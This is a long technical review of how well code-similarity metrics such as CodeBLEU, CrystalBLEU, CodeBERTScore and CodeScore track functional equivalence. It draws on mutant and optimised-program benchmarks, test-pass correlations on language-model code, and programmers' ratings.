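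To get programs that look different but behave alike, the researchers asked GPT-4 to speed up each reference solution. It could use a better algorithm or data structure, store results for reuse, or speed up either the most-used or the rarely used parts of the code. It could also answer that no improvement was possible. The PIE dataset already included faster versions of its programs.

To get programs that look alike but behave differently, Dristi and Dwyer used MutPy, a tool that automatically makes small changes to Python code, such as deleting an arithmetic operator or stopping a loop from running. Programmers normally use it to check whether a test suite catches such changes, but Dristi and Dwyer gave it a dummy suite and kept every changed program.

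They then labelled each pair with its functional similarity, measured by differential fuzzing and averaged over five runs. The fuzzing used 2,000 generated inputs for single functions and 1,000 for whole programs. GPT-4 drafted rules for valid inputs, and the researchers checked them by hand. For example, if a function takes a sorted list and its length, the fuzzer has to sort the list and supply the correct length.

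| Variant | Pairs | Mean surface similarity | Mean functional similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised | 465 | 0.644 | 0.985 |
| Mutated | 2,652 | 0.922 | 0.093 |

Surface similarity here is the average of two numbers, one based on the edit distance between the programs' texts and the other on their syntax trees. According to the labels, a few optimised programs are not fully equivalent, and many mutants still give the right answer on some inputs.

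### Equivalent programs that look different

Dristi and Dwyer first tested the metrics on 1,000 pairs of equivalent programs from PIE. A metric that tracked equivalence would score every pair about the same, however different the two programs looked. They measured how closely each metric's scores followed surface similarity. The last column shows the square of Spearman's ρ, which is the share of the variation in the scores' ranks associated with surface similarity.

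| Metric | Spearman's ρ with surface similarity | ρ² |
|---|---|---|
| CodeBERTScore | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| CodeBLEU | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| CrystalBLEU | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| CodeScore | 0.35 | 0.12 |

CodeBLEU correlates with the surface measure partly because both compare syntax trees. CodeBERTScore does not compare syntax trees, but its scores correlate just as closely with text and tree similarity.

CrystalBLEU often returned 0 because deleting frequent n-grams left some pairs with almost nothing in common. Dristi and Dwyer expect that its correlation with surface similarity would be higher with fewer zeros, so the lower correlation is not clearly a strength. CodeScore correlates least with surface similarity, but Dristi and Dwyer found that its scores varied widely on unfamiliar data, so the low correlation does not show that it identified the pairs as equivalent.

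### Mutants in place of unrelated programs

The next experiment kept the ShareCode design and changed only the non-equivalent pairs. Dristi and Dwyer drew 100 equivalent pairs from PIE and made 100 non-equivalent pairs by matching the slow solution to one problem with the fast solution to another. They then replaced those non-equivalent pairs with 100 mutants of the slow programs. Every mutant had a functional similarity of 0, meaning it disagreed with the original on all 1,000 inputs. They repeated the procedure ten times and averaged the results, so the ratios differ slightly from those calculated from the rounded means.

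| Metric | Equivalent pairs | Unrelated programs | Ratio | Mutants | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBLEU | 0.49 | 0.17 | 2.97 | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| CrystalBLEU | 0.39 | 0.05 | 8.60 | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| CodeBERTScore | 0.89 | 0.71 | 1.25 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| CodeScore | 0.59 | 0.45 | 1.33 | 0.98 | 0.60 |

All four ratios are above 1 with unrelated programs but below 1 with mutants, so programs that are wrong on every tested input score higher on average than correct ones. CodeScore gives these mutants an average of 0.98, even though its designers trained it on execution results.

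The equivalent pairs had a mean surface similarity of 0.76. The paper reports 0.49 for the mutants, but that figure must be for the unrelated programs, since mutants in LoCaL average 0.92.

CrystalBLEU's ratio falls the most, from 8.60 to 0.40. It starts high largely because the denominator is small. With unrelated programs, the gap between CrystalBLEU's two means is 0.34, almost the same as CodeBLEU's 0.32, but its ratio is nearly three times as large. Deleting common n-grams mainly pushes the scores of unrelated programs towards zero, as Eghbali and Pradel intended, and the result with unrelated programs supports their claim. Dristi and Dwyer call the choice of pairs a serious flaw in the experiment. The criticism is fair if the ratio is meant as evidence about equivalence, but less so if the aim is to tell related code from unrelated code.

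CodeBERTScore's ratio of 0.90 looks best only because its scores cover a narrow range. Subtracting 0.70 from every score lowers this ratio to 0.66, although the same subtraction raised the metric's earlier ratio to 19.

Dristi and Dwyer also ran CrystalBLEU with a lower setting than usual. They followed earlier work and deleted the 50 most frequent n-grams, while the repository's usage example deletes 500. *David vs. Goliath* (2025), a comparison of language models that write driving scenarios, reports that Eghbali and Pradel recommend 500, with 100 to 1,000 working best for Java and C++. Deleting more n-grams would probably not reverse the result, because a mutant shares nearly all its n-grams with the original, including rare ones, whereas an independently written solution shares mostly common ones. For f, deleting the frequent n-grams cut the closed form's score to 0 and the mutant's only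 to 0.82.

### Errors on the whole benchmark

Dristi and Dwyer also treated each score as an estimate of functional similarity and calculated the mean absolute error, the average distance between score and label. For comparison, they used 854 pairs from the test sets of *CodeScore*, which they relabelled with their own fuzzer, and Java pairs from ShareCode.

| Pairs | CodeBLEU | CrystalBLEU | CodeBERTScore | CodeScore |
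|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CodeScore* test pairs | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| LoCaL, all | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| LoCaL, optimised only | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| LoCaL, mutated only | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| ShareCode, Java | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.46 | – |

Labels lie between 0 and 1, so scoring every pair 0.5 would give an error of at most 0.5. All four metrics have much larger errors than that on LoCaL. The average labels imply that scoring every pair 1 would give an error of about 0.77, and scoring every pair 0 would give about 0.23.

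The results in the ShareCode row are also weak. The labels are all 0 or 1, so always answering 0.5 gives an error of 0.5, and the three metrics improve on this by at most 0.07. CrystalBLEU has a slightly larger error than CodeBLEU on this data, although its distinguishability on Java solutions from the same platform is four times CodeBLEU's.

The overall LoCaL figures are a poor basis for choosing between metrics because they depend heavily on the mix of pairs, 85% of which are mutants. CodeBERTScore has a small error on optimised programs and a very large one on mutants because it gives high scores to both, with an average of 0.91 across LoCaL. CrystalBLEU scores optimised programs far too low. Its error of 0.87 on these programs, whose functional similarity averages 0.985, implies a mean score of little more than 0.1. If the optimised and mutated pairs counted equally, CrystalBLEU would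 go from the smallest error of the four metrics to the largest (0.79), and CodeBERTScore would have the smallest (0.53).

All four metrics had their largest errors on pairs from APPS, followed by PIE. Both datasets contain whole programs instead of single functions. Among the 100 pairs with the largest errors for each metric, surface and functional similarity differed by 0.86 on average.

### Whether the pairs are too hard

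Dristi and Dwyer designed LoCaL to expose weaknesses in similarity metrics, so error rates on it do not represent those in ordinary use. They define two difficult regions, one for programs that look similar but behave differently and one for programs that look different but behave the same. In the first region, surface similarity is at least 0.90 and functional similarity is at most 0.10. They chose the cut-offs for each region by searching for the values that maximised the difference between the metrics' errors inside and outside it. About 60% of LoCaL's mutants fall in the first region.

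None of the 854 *CodeScore* test pairs contains a near-copy of the reference that fails on almost every input. Dristi and Dwyer rightly present this as a gap in earlier evaluations. But language models wrote the candidates in those pairs from a task description, so the absence also suggests that such models rarely produce near-copies that fail this badly. Near-copies are much more likely in program repair, optimisation and refactoring, where the candidate starts out as the original program. Results on the mutants are therefore a better guide to those tasks than to writing code from scratch.

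Real contest submissions offer a test between the two extremes. *CSSG* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) drew 26,989 sets of three programs from CodeContests+, a collection of more than 13 million correct and incorrect submissions to 11,690 problems. Each set has two correct solutions and one incorrect solution to the same problem in the same language. The test was whether a correct solution was more similar to the other correct one than to the incorrect one. Recognising the task does not help, because all three programs address the same one, and nobody altered a program to mislead a metric.

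They report *Cohen's d*, the difference between the two groups' mean scores divided by their pooled standard deviation. Subtracting a baseline does not change *d*, because the difference and the standard deviation both stay the same. *d* is 0 when the means are equal, and statisticians conventionally call 0.2 a small effect.

| Metric | C++ | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.12 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
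| CodeBLEU | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| TSED | 0.18 | 0.21 | −0.02 |
| CSSG | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

Lu and colleagues propose CSSG, a metric that compares graphs of how data and control pass between statements by counting the edits needed to turn one graph into the other. CSSG has the highest value in every language, but none of the values is large. If the scores followed normal distributions with equal spread, a correct pair would outscore an incorrect one about 53% of the time with BLEU (0.12) and about 56% with CSSG (0.22), compared with 50% for guessing. When the programs were in different languages, BLEU averaged 0.005 and CodeBLEU −0.04.

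The metrics separate unrelated programs well, do little better than guessing on real wrong submissions, and rank mutants the wrong way round. The objection that LoCaL is too hard explains why its ratios fall below 1, but not why the high ratios of the ShareCode test also disappear on ordinary wrong submissions. Lu and colleagues did not test CrystalBLEU or any embedding-based metric, so how well those metrics handle real wrong submissions is unknown.

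A much smaller experiment covers more metrics and uses well-known algorithms. Zhang and Lu (2026), in *Rethinking Code Similarity for Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs*, assembled 30 pairs of programs by hand. In one pair, two route-planning programs are identical except that one calls `argmin` and always travels to the nearest unvisited place, while the other calls `argmax` and travels to the farthest. Other pairs contain a recursive and an iterative version of one algorithm, or two different sorting algorithms. The table leaves out three pairs that look alike and give the same results.

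| Metric | Similar text, different results (3 pairs) | Different text, same method and results (6 pairs) | Different text and method, same results (18 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| BLEU | 0.94 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| CrystalBLEU | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| CodeBLEU | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| CodeBERTScore | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| Jina code embedding | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3 embedding (0.6B) | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.73 |

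Every metric, including the two general embedding models in the last rows, gives its highest average score to the look-alike pairs that produce different results. Scores are lower for pairs that produce the same results, and lower still when the two programs use different methods, although the method does not affect functional equivalence. The experiment has only three look-alike pairs with different results, and two of them are versions of a bin-packing program with slightly different settings. It therefore cannot show how often this happens, but it does show that the same pattern appears without automatic mutants.

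In Zhang and Lu's results, one pair has a CodeBERTScore of only 0.24, far below the average of 0.71 to 0.78 for unrelated programs on the raw scale. They therefore probably used rescaled scores, which are not comparable with Dristi and Dwyer's.

### Whether absolute error is a fair test

Most of these metrics are not presented as estimates of the share of inputs on which two programs agree. Zhou and colleagues say that how a metric ranks candidates matters more than the scores themselves. A metric that gave every correct program 0.30 and every wrong one 0.20 would rank them perfectly and still have a large absolute error. For BLEU-type metrics and CodeBERTScore, the errors on LoCaL matter mainly to people who apply a fixed cut-off or read a score as a degree of equivalence. Absolute error is a fairer test of CodeScore, because its designers trained it to predict the results of running code.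 Its error rises from 0.08 on its own test data to 0.75 on LoCaL, although retraining it with LoCaL pairs reduces the error.

The ratios below 1 are harder to dismiss on these grounds, because they mean that mutants have the higher mean score, and no baseline can reverse the order of two means. Raising scores to a power can reverse it in principle, so the ratios don't depend only on ranking. Average precision on SeqCoBench does depend only on ranking, and there too the metrics did worse than one that only separated out unrelated programs and ordered the rest at random.

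A user who ranks candidates compares several programs with one reference, whereas Dristi and Dwyer's means combine pairs from many references. A more direct test would count how often a reference's mutant scores higher than its optimised version. LoCaL contains the programs for this test, but Dristi and Dwyer report only correlations, mean scores and errors.

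## Correlation with test results on code written by language models

Programs that language models write fail in more varied ways than mutants do. Several groups have collected such programs, run each benchmark's tests on them, and correlated the metric scores with the test results. They usually label a program 1 if it passes every test and 0 if it fails any. The metrics compare each program with the benchmark's own solution.

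Each kind of error appears in these samples as often as a particular model makes it. The resulting correlation is useful for evaluating similar models, but it may not hold for a model that makes different mistakes.

### Early comparisons with BLEU

In *SPoC*, Kulal and colleagues (2019) built a set of programs with test cases because earlier work had relied on BLEU and exact match, which they said measure only syntactic similarity. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) compared BLEU directly with test results, using programs that OpenAI's Codex, a GPT model trained on public GitHub code, had written for the HumanEval problems. For each problem, they plotted the BLEU scores of passing and failing programs separately. The two distributions overlapped heavily, and failing programs often scored higher than passing ones.

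The published plot shows four randomly chosen problems and gives no correlation coefficient. It shows that no BLEU cut-off cleanly separates passing programs from failing ones, but not how often BLEU scores a failing program above a passing one. The two groups' scores can overlap heavily even if BLEU correlates moderately with passing. For example, if a passing program outscores a failing one 70% of the time, and both groups' scores follow normal curves of equal width, the curves still share about 71% of their area.

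Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) found in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* that BLEU was sometimes negatively correlated with accuracy. BLEU rose as the problems got harder, although the models did worse on them, and weaker models could match or beat the BLEU scores of stronger ones (quoted in *User Centric Evaluation of Code Generation Tools*, 2024). The best model solved only 1.1% of the problems, so comparisons of these BLEU averages are mostly between wrong programs and other wrong programs.

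### Ranking programs for the same problem

Zhou and colleagues tested nine metrics on programs that a later Codex model wrote for HumanEval, using the original Python benchmark and its translations into three other languages. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of Kendall's τ over three runs.

| Metric | Java | C++ | Python | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.481 ± 0.030 | 0.112 ± 0.059 | 0.393 ± 0.083 | 0.248 ± 0.075 |
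| CodeBLEU | 0.496 ± 0.034 | 0.175 ± 0.021 | 0.366 ± 0.079 | 0.261 ± 0.065 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.516 ± 0.052 | 0.262 ± 0.073 | 0.368 ± 0.092 | 0.279 ± 0.092 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.525 ± 0.049 | 0.270 ± 0.073 | 0.365 ± 0.094 | 0.261 ± 0.077 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.508 ± 0.060 | 0.258 ± 0.091 | 0.338 ± 0.103 | 0.271 ± 0.078 |
| METEOR | 0.558 ± 0.058 | 0.301 ± 0.061 | 0.418 ± 0.090 | 0.324 ± 0.075 |
| chrF | 0.532 ± 0.067 | 0.319 ± 0.056 | 0.394 ± 0.096 | 0.302 ± 0.073 |
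| CrystalBLEU | 0.471 ± 0.024 | 0.046 ± 0.009 | 0.391 ± 0.080 | 0.118 ± 0.057 |
| CodeBERTScore | 0.553 ± 0.068 | 0.327 ± 0.086 | 0.422 ± 0.090 | 0.319 ± 0.054 |

Zhou and colleagues compared each program only with others written for the same problem, and their formula for τ leaves out ties. With pass-or-fail labels, every remaining pair has one passing and one failing program, and (1 + τ)/2 is the share of pairs in which the passing program scores higher. In Python, that share is 71% for CodeBERTScore and 70% for BLEU, compared with 50% for guessing. For CodeBERTScore, it is 78% in Java and 66% in C++.

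All nine metrics therefore carry some information about correctness, but the table does not show which is best. In Python, the highest and lowest values differ by 0.084, and the standard deviations range from 0.079 to 0.103. The standard deviations may overstate the uncertainty, because a hard set of problems probably lowers every metric's τ at once. Comparing the metrics run by run would settle this, but Zhou and colleagues report only averages. Some differences in C++, such as CodeBERTScore's lead over BLEU and CrystalBLEU, are too large to dismiss.

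CrystalBLEU's low correlations in C++ and JavaScript may be due to how often it returns a score of 0. On other Python programs, Naik found that CrystalBLEU gave equal scores to two models' answers to the same problem in 48% of comparisons, compared with 3% for CodeBERTScore.

Maveli and colleagues made a similar comparison in an appendix to their work on SeqCoBench and got similar results for Python, where τ was 0.405 for BLEU, 0.443 for METEOR and 0.449 for CodeBERTScore. BERTScore reached only 0.355, although it had done better than CodeBERTScore on their edited programs. CodeScore, the metric trained on execution results, had the lowest τ in both Python (0.295) and Java (0.306).

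In their table, CodeBERTScore's correlations averaged over the four languages are 0.43 for Kendall's τ, 0.36 for Spearman's ρ and 0.38 for Pearson, which contradicts the caption's claim that no metric has an average correlation above 0.31. Results for the same metric can also differ widely between studies. CrystalBLEU's τ for JavaScript is 0.295 in this table and 0.118 in Zhou and colleagues' table.

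### Newer results for the same metrics

*MATCH* (Ghoummaid, Tchuiev and colleagues, 2025) introduced a metric that compares code with the task description, and reran the older metrics as baselines. Its HumanEval programs came from the same Codex model that Zhou and colleagues used, so these results recalculate earlier ones and add no evidence about newer models. It also used MBPP-Eval, a test set from *CodeScore* with about 24 programs per task, each labelled with the share of tests it passes. The table gives Kendall's τ for Python.

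| Metric | HumanEval | MBPP-Eval |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.361 | 0.132 |
| CodeBLEU | 0.388 | 0.150 |
| chrF | 0.439 | 0.180 |
| METEOR | 0.426 | 0.183 |
| CodeBERTScore | 0.464 | 0.240 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.382 | 0.250 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.390 | 0.268 |

On HumanEval, CodeBERTScore has the highest τ of these metrics in all four languages, but it leads chrF by only 0.01 to 0.03. On MBPP-Eval, every correlation is lower, and ROUGE-1, which only counts shared tokens regardless of order, has the highest.

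The drop has several possible causes, because the two datasets differ in more than their problems. MBPP-Eval mixes programs from several models. Its labels are also finer, so a metric has to rank a program that passes 30% of the tests above one that passes 20%, although both are wrong.

### Pooling programs across problems and models

Naik obtained much weaker correlations by pooling the programs. Ten models, including GPT-4, each answered the 164 HumanEval problems and 257 MBPP problems, producing 4,210 programs. Naik computed the point-biserial correlation between each score and whether a program passed all the tests.

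| Score | Correlation with passing |
|---|---|
| Edit similarity | 0.186 |
| CodeBERTScore | 0.162 |
| BERTScore | 0.103 |

Edit similarity is 1 minus the ratio of the number of single-character edits needed to turn one program into the other to the length of the longer program. It correlates slightly more strongly with correctness than either neural metric does. Edit similarity and CodeBERTScore also give similar rankings (Kendall's τ = 0.72, Spearman's ρ = 0.89).

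The p-values are tiny (about 3 × 10⁻²⁶ for CodeBERTScore), but with thousands of programs this shows only that the correlation is not zero. CodeBERTScore's correlation with passing is 0.162, so it accounts for 2.6% of the variance in passing. Given the score's standard deviation of 0.131 over the pool and a pass rate of about 45%, passing programs scored only about 0.04 higher on average than failing ones.

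Pooling programs from different problems can weaken the correlation because scores also depend on the problem. Suppose problem A has one obvious solution, so every attempt resembles the reference. Passing programs score 0.95 and failing ones 0.90. Problem B can be solved in many ways, so passing programs score 0.75 and failing ones 0.70. Within each problem, every passing program outscores every failing one, so τ is 1. Pooling lowers τ because A's failing programs outscore B's passing ones.

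Now suppose A is hard, with one passing program and three failing ones, and B is easy, with three passing and one failing. Pooling them gives 16 comparisons between a passing and a failing program. The metric gets nine wrong, because each of B's three passing programs scores below each of A's three failing ones. The pooled τ is (7 − 9)/16, or −0.13.

Hendrycks and colleagues found that BLEU rose with difficulty on APPS, which lowers a pooled correlation. *PROBE* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) tested six models on problems from IBM's CodeNet collection and found the opposite pattern, with CodeBLEU and correctness both falling sharply as the problems got harder. Pooling those results would raise the correlation, even if the metric could not distinguish right from wrong answers to the same problem.

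Differences between models have a similar effect and explain nearly all of Naik's result. Naik's tables give each model's mean CodeBERTScore and pass rate on both benchmarks. The covariance between these averages, weighted by number of problems, is 0.0100. The published correlation and standard deviations imply a covariance of 0.0106 over all programs, so about 95% of the association comes from differences between models and benchmarks. Almost half comes from two models, CodeLLaMA-13B and WizardCoder-13B, which passed under 3% of the problems and had below-average scores.

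The remaining correlation, within a single model's answers to one benchmark, is about 0.01. Naik does not report this figure, but it follows from the tables. If a model's answer to one problem scores higher than its answer to another, the higher-scoring answer is barely more likely to be correct.

Someone choosing among several answers to one problem needs a metric that ranks those answers correctly, so the correlation within each problem matters. The pooled correlation is more relevant to someone who accepts any program with a score above 0.9, because they apply the same cut-off to every problem.

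However, pooling may not explain the whole gap between the studies. Zhou and colleagues mention the restriction to a single problem only for Kendall's τ. Ghoummaid and colleagues report a Pearson correlation of 0.388 for CodeBERTScore on HumanEval in Python, which equals the point-biserial coefficient when the labels are pass or fail. If the problems were pooled for this correlation, the difference from 0.162 must have another cause. Naik's programs also varied more in form. StarChat2's HumanEval answers had a mean CodeBERTScore of only 0.50, below the usual score for unrelated programs, although over a third of them passed. Some of the answers that failed may have contained stray text or hardly any code.

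### Renaming variables and functions

Naik also tested whether harmless renaming affects the scores, by replacing names and correlating the new scores with the old ones. The mean score before renaming was 0.879, higher than the mean of 0.79 for all the programs, so this test seems to cover only some of them.

| Change | Mean CodeBERTScore | Kendall's τ with the original scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.879 | – |
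| Generic variable names in the candidate | 0.847 | 0.811 |
| Generic variable names in the reference | 0.842 | 0.820 |
| Generic variable names in both | 0.904 | 0.806 |
| Same function name in both | 0.881 | 0.926 |
| Different function names | 0.872 | 0.918 |

Naik concludes that the metric is robust because the order of the programs mostly survives. A τ of 0.811 means that about 9% of pairs swap order. But the test renames the variables in every candidate, so most of the drop cancels out when the candidates are compared with each other. In practice, one candidate may use the reference's names while another does not. Generic names lower a candidate's score by 0.032 on average, about three quarters of the average gap between passing and failing programs in the full pool. A correct program can therefore easily score below a wrong one that shares more of the reference's names.

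### What a correlation of 0.4 can hide

A metric can reach a τ of 0.4 without detecting any subtle error. Suppose 40% of the failing programs are obviously broken, for example because the model stopped halfway or solved a different task, and the metric always ranks these below the passing ones. The other 60% are near-misses with subtle errors, and the metric ranks them above or below the passing programs at random. It then ranks 70% of the pairs correctly (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5), which gives a τ of 0.4. The HumanEval studies report about the same value for Python. Zhou and colleagues do not separate failures by type, so their results do not measure how well the metrics rank near-misses.

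As Chen and colleagues point out, one reference cannot represent every correct solution, so the correlation with test results also depends on how the models tend to write code. If most correct answers use the same method as the reference, a metric that rewards similarity to it will look accurate.

The labels also contain errors, because some wrong programs pass their tests. Hendrycks and colleagues checked by hand one model's passing programs for problems with two or three tests. They found that 8 of 12 were wrong for problems with two tests, and 1 of 6 for problems with three. They reported error rates of about 1% or less because they divided by all the problems with that number of tests, most of which the model had failed. That calculation is right for a model's overall accuracy, but a correlation compares passing programs with failing ones, so the share of passing programs that are wrong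 matters more.

Such errors can make a metric look better or worse than it is. A program with an off-by-one error that passes the tests probably still resembles the reference, so its high score counts in the metric's favour. If a program passes by always printing "YES", it probably looks nothing like the reference, and its low score counts against the metric even though the program is wrong.

### Stronger models and nearly correct programs

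Stronger models produce fewer obviously broken programs, so metrics have fewer easy failures to reject. *CONCUR* (Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of this. The study gave 23 models one attempt at each of 115 problems that called for Java programs running several threads at once. It labelled the programs using a compiler and Java PathFinder, a tool that runs a program under every possible ordering of its threads, within set limits, and reports errors such as deadlocks.

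Of the 112 Mistral 7B programs that failed, 103 did not compile, compared with 2 of 26 for GPT-5 and none of 39 for Gemini 3 Pro. Newer models have since been released, but the failures of strong models were already mostly programs that compiled and then ran incorrectly.

Huang and colleagues also scored the programs with CodeBLEU, using only its syntax-tree and data-flow parts. The table shows six of the 23 models.

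| Model | Problems passed | Mean CodeBLEU |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 0.576 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 68% | 0.579 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66% | 0.574 |
| WizardCoder 33B | 42% | 0.458 |
| Zephyr 7B | 3% | 0.531 |
| Mistral 7B | 3% | 0.503 |

Across all 23 models, Spearman's ρ between pass rate and CodeBLEU is 0.64, calculated from the full table. The four models with the most passes also have the four highest CodeBLEU scores, so the metric separates the strongest group from the rest. Within the top three, the pass rate varies by 11 percentage points but CodeBLEU by only 0.005. Two models that passed almost no problems also have higher CodeBLEU scores than WizardCoder, which passed 48.

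Individual programs show the same weakness. Correct programs had a higher median CodeBLEU score than incorrect ones, but the two groups overlapped substantially.

A passing label in this study does not show that a program is equivalent to the reference, because Java PathFinder looks for crashes and threading errors and does not check whether the output is right. Huang and colleagues inspected 115 of the accepted programs and found nine that were wrong, including four that passed incorrect variables.

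*PCEval* (2026) tests code for Arduino circuit boards by running it in a simulator. On one task, GPT-4.1's successful programs had a mean CodeBLEU of 0.53 and its failed ones 0.52. On another, o3-mini's successful programs had a mean of 0.48 and its failed ones 0.44. The paper suggests that the failures come from small but critical errors, such as a wrong pin number, in code that otherwise mostly matches a correct program. These are selected examples of close scores, so they don't show how large the gap usually is.

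Both studies suggest that the metrics become less useful as candidates improve, but neither measures how the correlation within a problem changes. A falling correlation would not prove that the metrics had become less useful, because the point-biserial correlation also depends on the share of programs that pass. If passing programs score 0.8 standard deviations higher on average than failing ones, the correlation is 0.40 when half of them pass and only 0.17 when 95% pass. Researchers could instead measure how often a passing program outscores a failing one for the same problem, which does not depend on the pass rate in this way. This requires problems that a model sometimes solves and sometimes fails, and a benchmark as easy as HumanEval has few of these for strong models.

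## Agreement with programmers' judgements and with editing effort

Many code datasets have no tests, so researchers validated metrics on such data by asking programmers to rate the programs and measuring how closely the metrics' scores followed the ratings. The main studies appeared between 2019 and 2023 and used systems that are now obsolete, but later evaluations, such as *David vs. Goliath*, still rely on their results when choosing metrics.

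### Ratings of translated methods

Tran et al. (2019), in *Does BLEU Score Work for Code Migration?*, tested BLEU on Java methods that translation systems had converted to C#. They collected 34,209 methods that developers had ported by hand and sampled 375 translations from each system. One developer, with more than eight years' experience in both languages, compared the translations with the hand-ported versions. The 2,250 ratings took about 45 hours, or 72 seconds each.

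A rating of 4 meant that the two methods did the same thing. Lower ratings measured how willing the rater was to repair the translation, from 3 (wrong, but worth fixing) to 0 (useless), so only the difference between 3 and 4 reflects equivalence.

Spearman's ρ between BLEU and programmers' ratings was 0.52, 0.57 and 0.66 for three systems, correlations that Tran and colleagues call weak. One translation got full marks from the programmers but a BLEU score of 0.4, partly because it used an indexed `for` loop where the reference used `foreach`. Another had a BLEU score of 0.67 although a misplaced brace stopped it from compiling.

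Tran and colleagues also built an artificial system by shuffling another system's translations in a way that leaves BLEU unchanged. BLEU checks the order of tokens only within n-grams, so the matching pieces of a translation can change places without affecting the score. The average BLEU score stayed the same, but the average rating fell from 0.88 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, about one step on the five-point scale. This shows that BLEU can miss serious damage. However, at least some of the shuffled code would not compile (one method begins `public bool } String name )`), and strong language models now rarely write code with that problem.

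Tran and colleagues' metric, RUBY, had an average correlation of 0.78 with the ratings, compared with 0.58 for BLEU. They had used correlations with the same ratings to decide which program representations to prioritize in RUBY, so this was not an independent test.

The ratings may be too generous. Translations by a system called lpSMT received an average rating of 0.879. The second-highest rating counts as 0.75, so more than half of the 375 translations must have received the top rating. Yet Tran and colleagues could build syntax trees for only 123 of them. Either the developer gave high ratings to many translations that do not parse, or the parser rejected valid code. The first seems more likely, since Tran and colleagues mention translations with syntax errors that still made sense to a person.

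### The ratings behind CodeBLEU

Ren and colleagues asked ten programmers to rate the output of several systems from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good), using 50 inputs for each of three tasks. The table gives the Pearson correlation between the ratings and each metric. For comparison, the last row replaces the metric with each system's rank by rating, starting at 1 for the lowest-rated.

| Score | Code from a description | Java to C# | Bug fixing |
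|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBLEU | 0.977 | 0.970 | 0.979 |
| BLEU | 0.967 | 0.940 | 0.923 |
| Exact match | 0.912 | 0.968 | 0.999 |
| Position in the ranking | 0.966 | 0.977 | 0.963 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that CodeBLEU agrees with programmers better than BLEU does. But they calculate the correlation coefficients from only the systems' average scores, which leaves four data points for each of the first two tasks and three for bug fixing. With so few points, a score that puts the systems in the right order can easily reach 0.9. On translation, simply numbering the systems gives a higher correlation than CodeBLEU does.

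CodeBLEU's largest reported advantage over BLEU, on bug fixing, also appears to result from a mistake. The averages published in the same paper give BLEU a correlation of 0.98, slightly above CodeBLEU's, instead of the reported 0.923. The recommended weights raised the three correlations by only 0.001 to 0.005. None of these figures measures how well CodeBLEU ranks two programs written for the same task.

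### Grades for short Python programs

*Out of the BLEU*, a larger study by Evtikhiev, Bogomolov and colleagues (2022), tested six metrics on two Python datasets. The first, CoNaLa, contains Stack Overflow questions whose answers are mostly one line long. Developers graded 2,360 snippets written by five models and 500 reference answers. There were 16 graders according to the survey description, although the introduction says 12. Each model-written snippet received about 4.5 grades. The second dataset, Hearthstone, contains classes that describe cards in a computer game, and four graders each rated all 198 snippets.

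The grades ran from 0 (irrelevant) to 4 (solves the problem). Each snippet had only four or five grades, too few for a stable score, so Evtikhiev and colleagues compared whole models. To get enough pairs, they created artificial models by replacing 1% to 30% of a real model's answers with better or worse ones. They then checked whether each metric agreed with the human grades on which model in a pair, if either, was significantly better.

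The table shows how often they disagreed. The first three columns cover pairs of models whose metric scores on CoNaLa differed significantly, grouped by the size of the difference on a scale of 0 to 100. The last two also include pairs whose scores did not differ significantly.

| Metric | Gap of 2–5 | Gap of 5–10 | Gap of 10 or more | All CoNaLa pairs | All Hearthstone pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
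| chrF | 16.2% | 2.8% | 0% | 8.5% | 28.3% |
| ROUGE-L | 12.0% | 3.7% | 0% | 10.7% | 20.9% |
| METEOR | 14.8% | 9.3% | 0% | 14.2% | 42.1% |
| CodeBLEU | 9.4% | 5.8% | 0% | 16.5% | 62.5% |
| BLEU | 15.1% | 12.0% | 0.6% | 18.0% | 45.1% |
| RUBY | 21.0% | 4.7% | 0% | 19.2% | 33.6% |

Evtikhiev and colleagues conclude that no metric reliably ranks two models whose scores differ by less than five points on CoNaLa or two points on Hearthstone. They count a metric as reliable if it disagrees with the graders on at most 5% of pairs. Even with gaps of five to ten points on CoNaLa, BLEU, METEOR and CodeBLEU exceed that limit. On Hearthstone, BLEU disagreed with the graders on 27% of the pairs it separated by four points or more.

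The exact percentages depend on the artificial models, which all derive from five real models on CoNaLa and two on Hearthstone. Two real models show the problem more directly. On CoNaLa, Codex scored 33.0 on BLEU and the best version of TranX, an older system, scored 33.1, but the graders gave Codex 60 out of 100 and TranX 40. TranX had trained on CoNaLa, whereas Codex had only three examples, so TranX had probably learned to imitate the style of the references.

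RUBY had the most disagreements on CoNaLa, despite its good results on Tran and colleagues' translations. CoNaLa's one-line answers leave little structure for it to compare.

Zhou and colleagues later used the CoNaLa grades to test CodeBERTScore on individual snippets, comparing only answers to the same question. Kendall's τ was 0.517 for CodeBERTScore, 0.470 for chrF, 0.420 for ROUGE-L, 0.374 for BLEU and 0.350 for CodeBLEU. These values mean that, excluding ties, CodeBERTScore agreed with the graders on 76% of pairs, chrF on 74% and CodeBLEU on 68%. Noise probably lowers all these figures because each snippet had so few grades.

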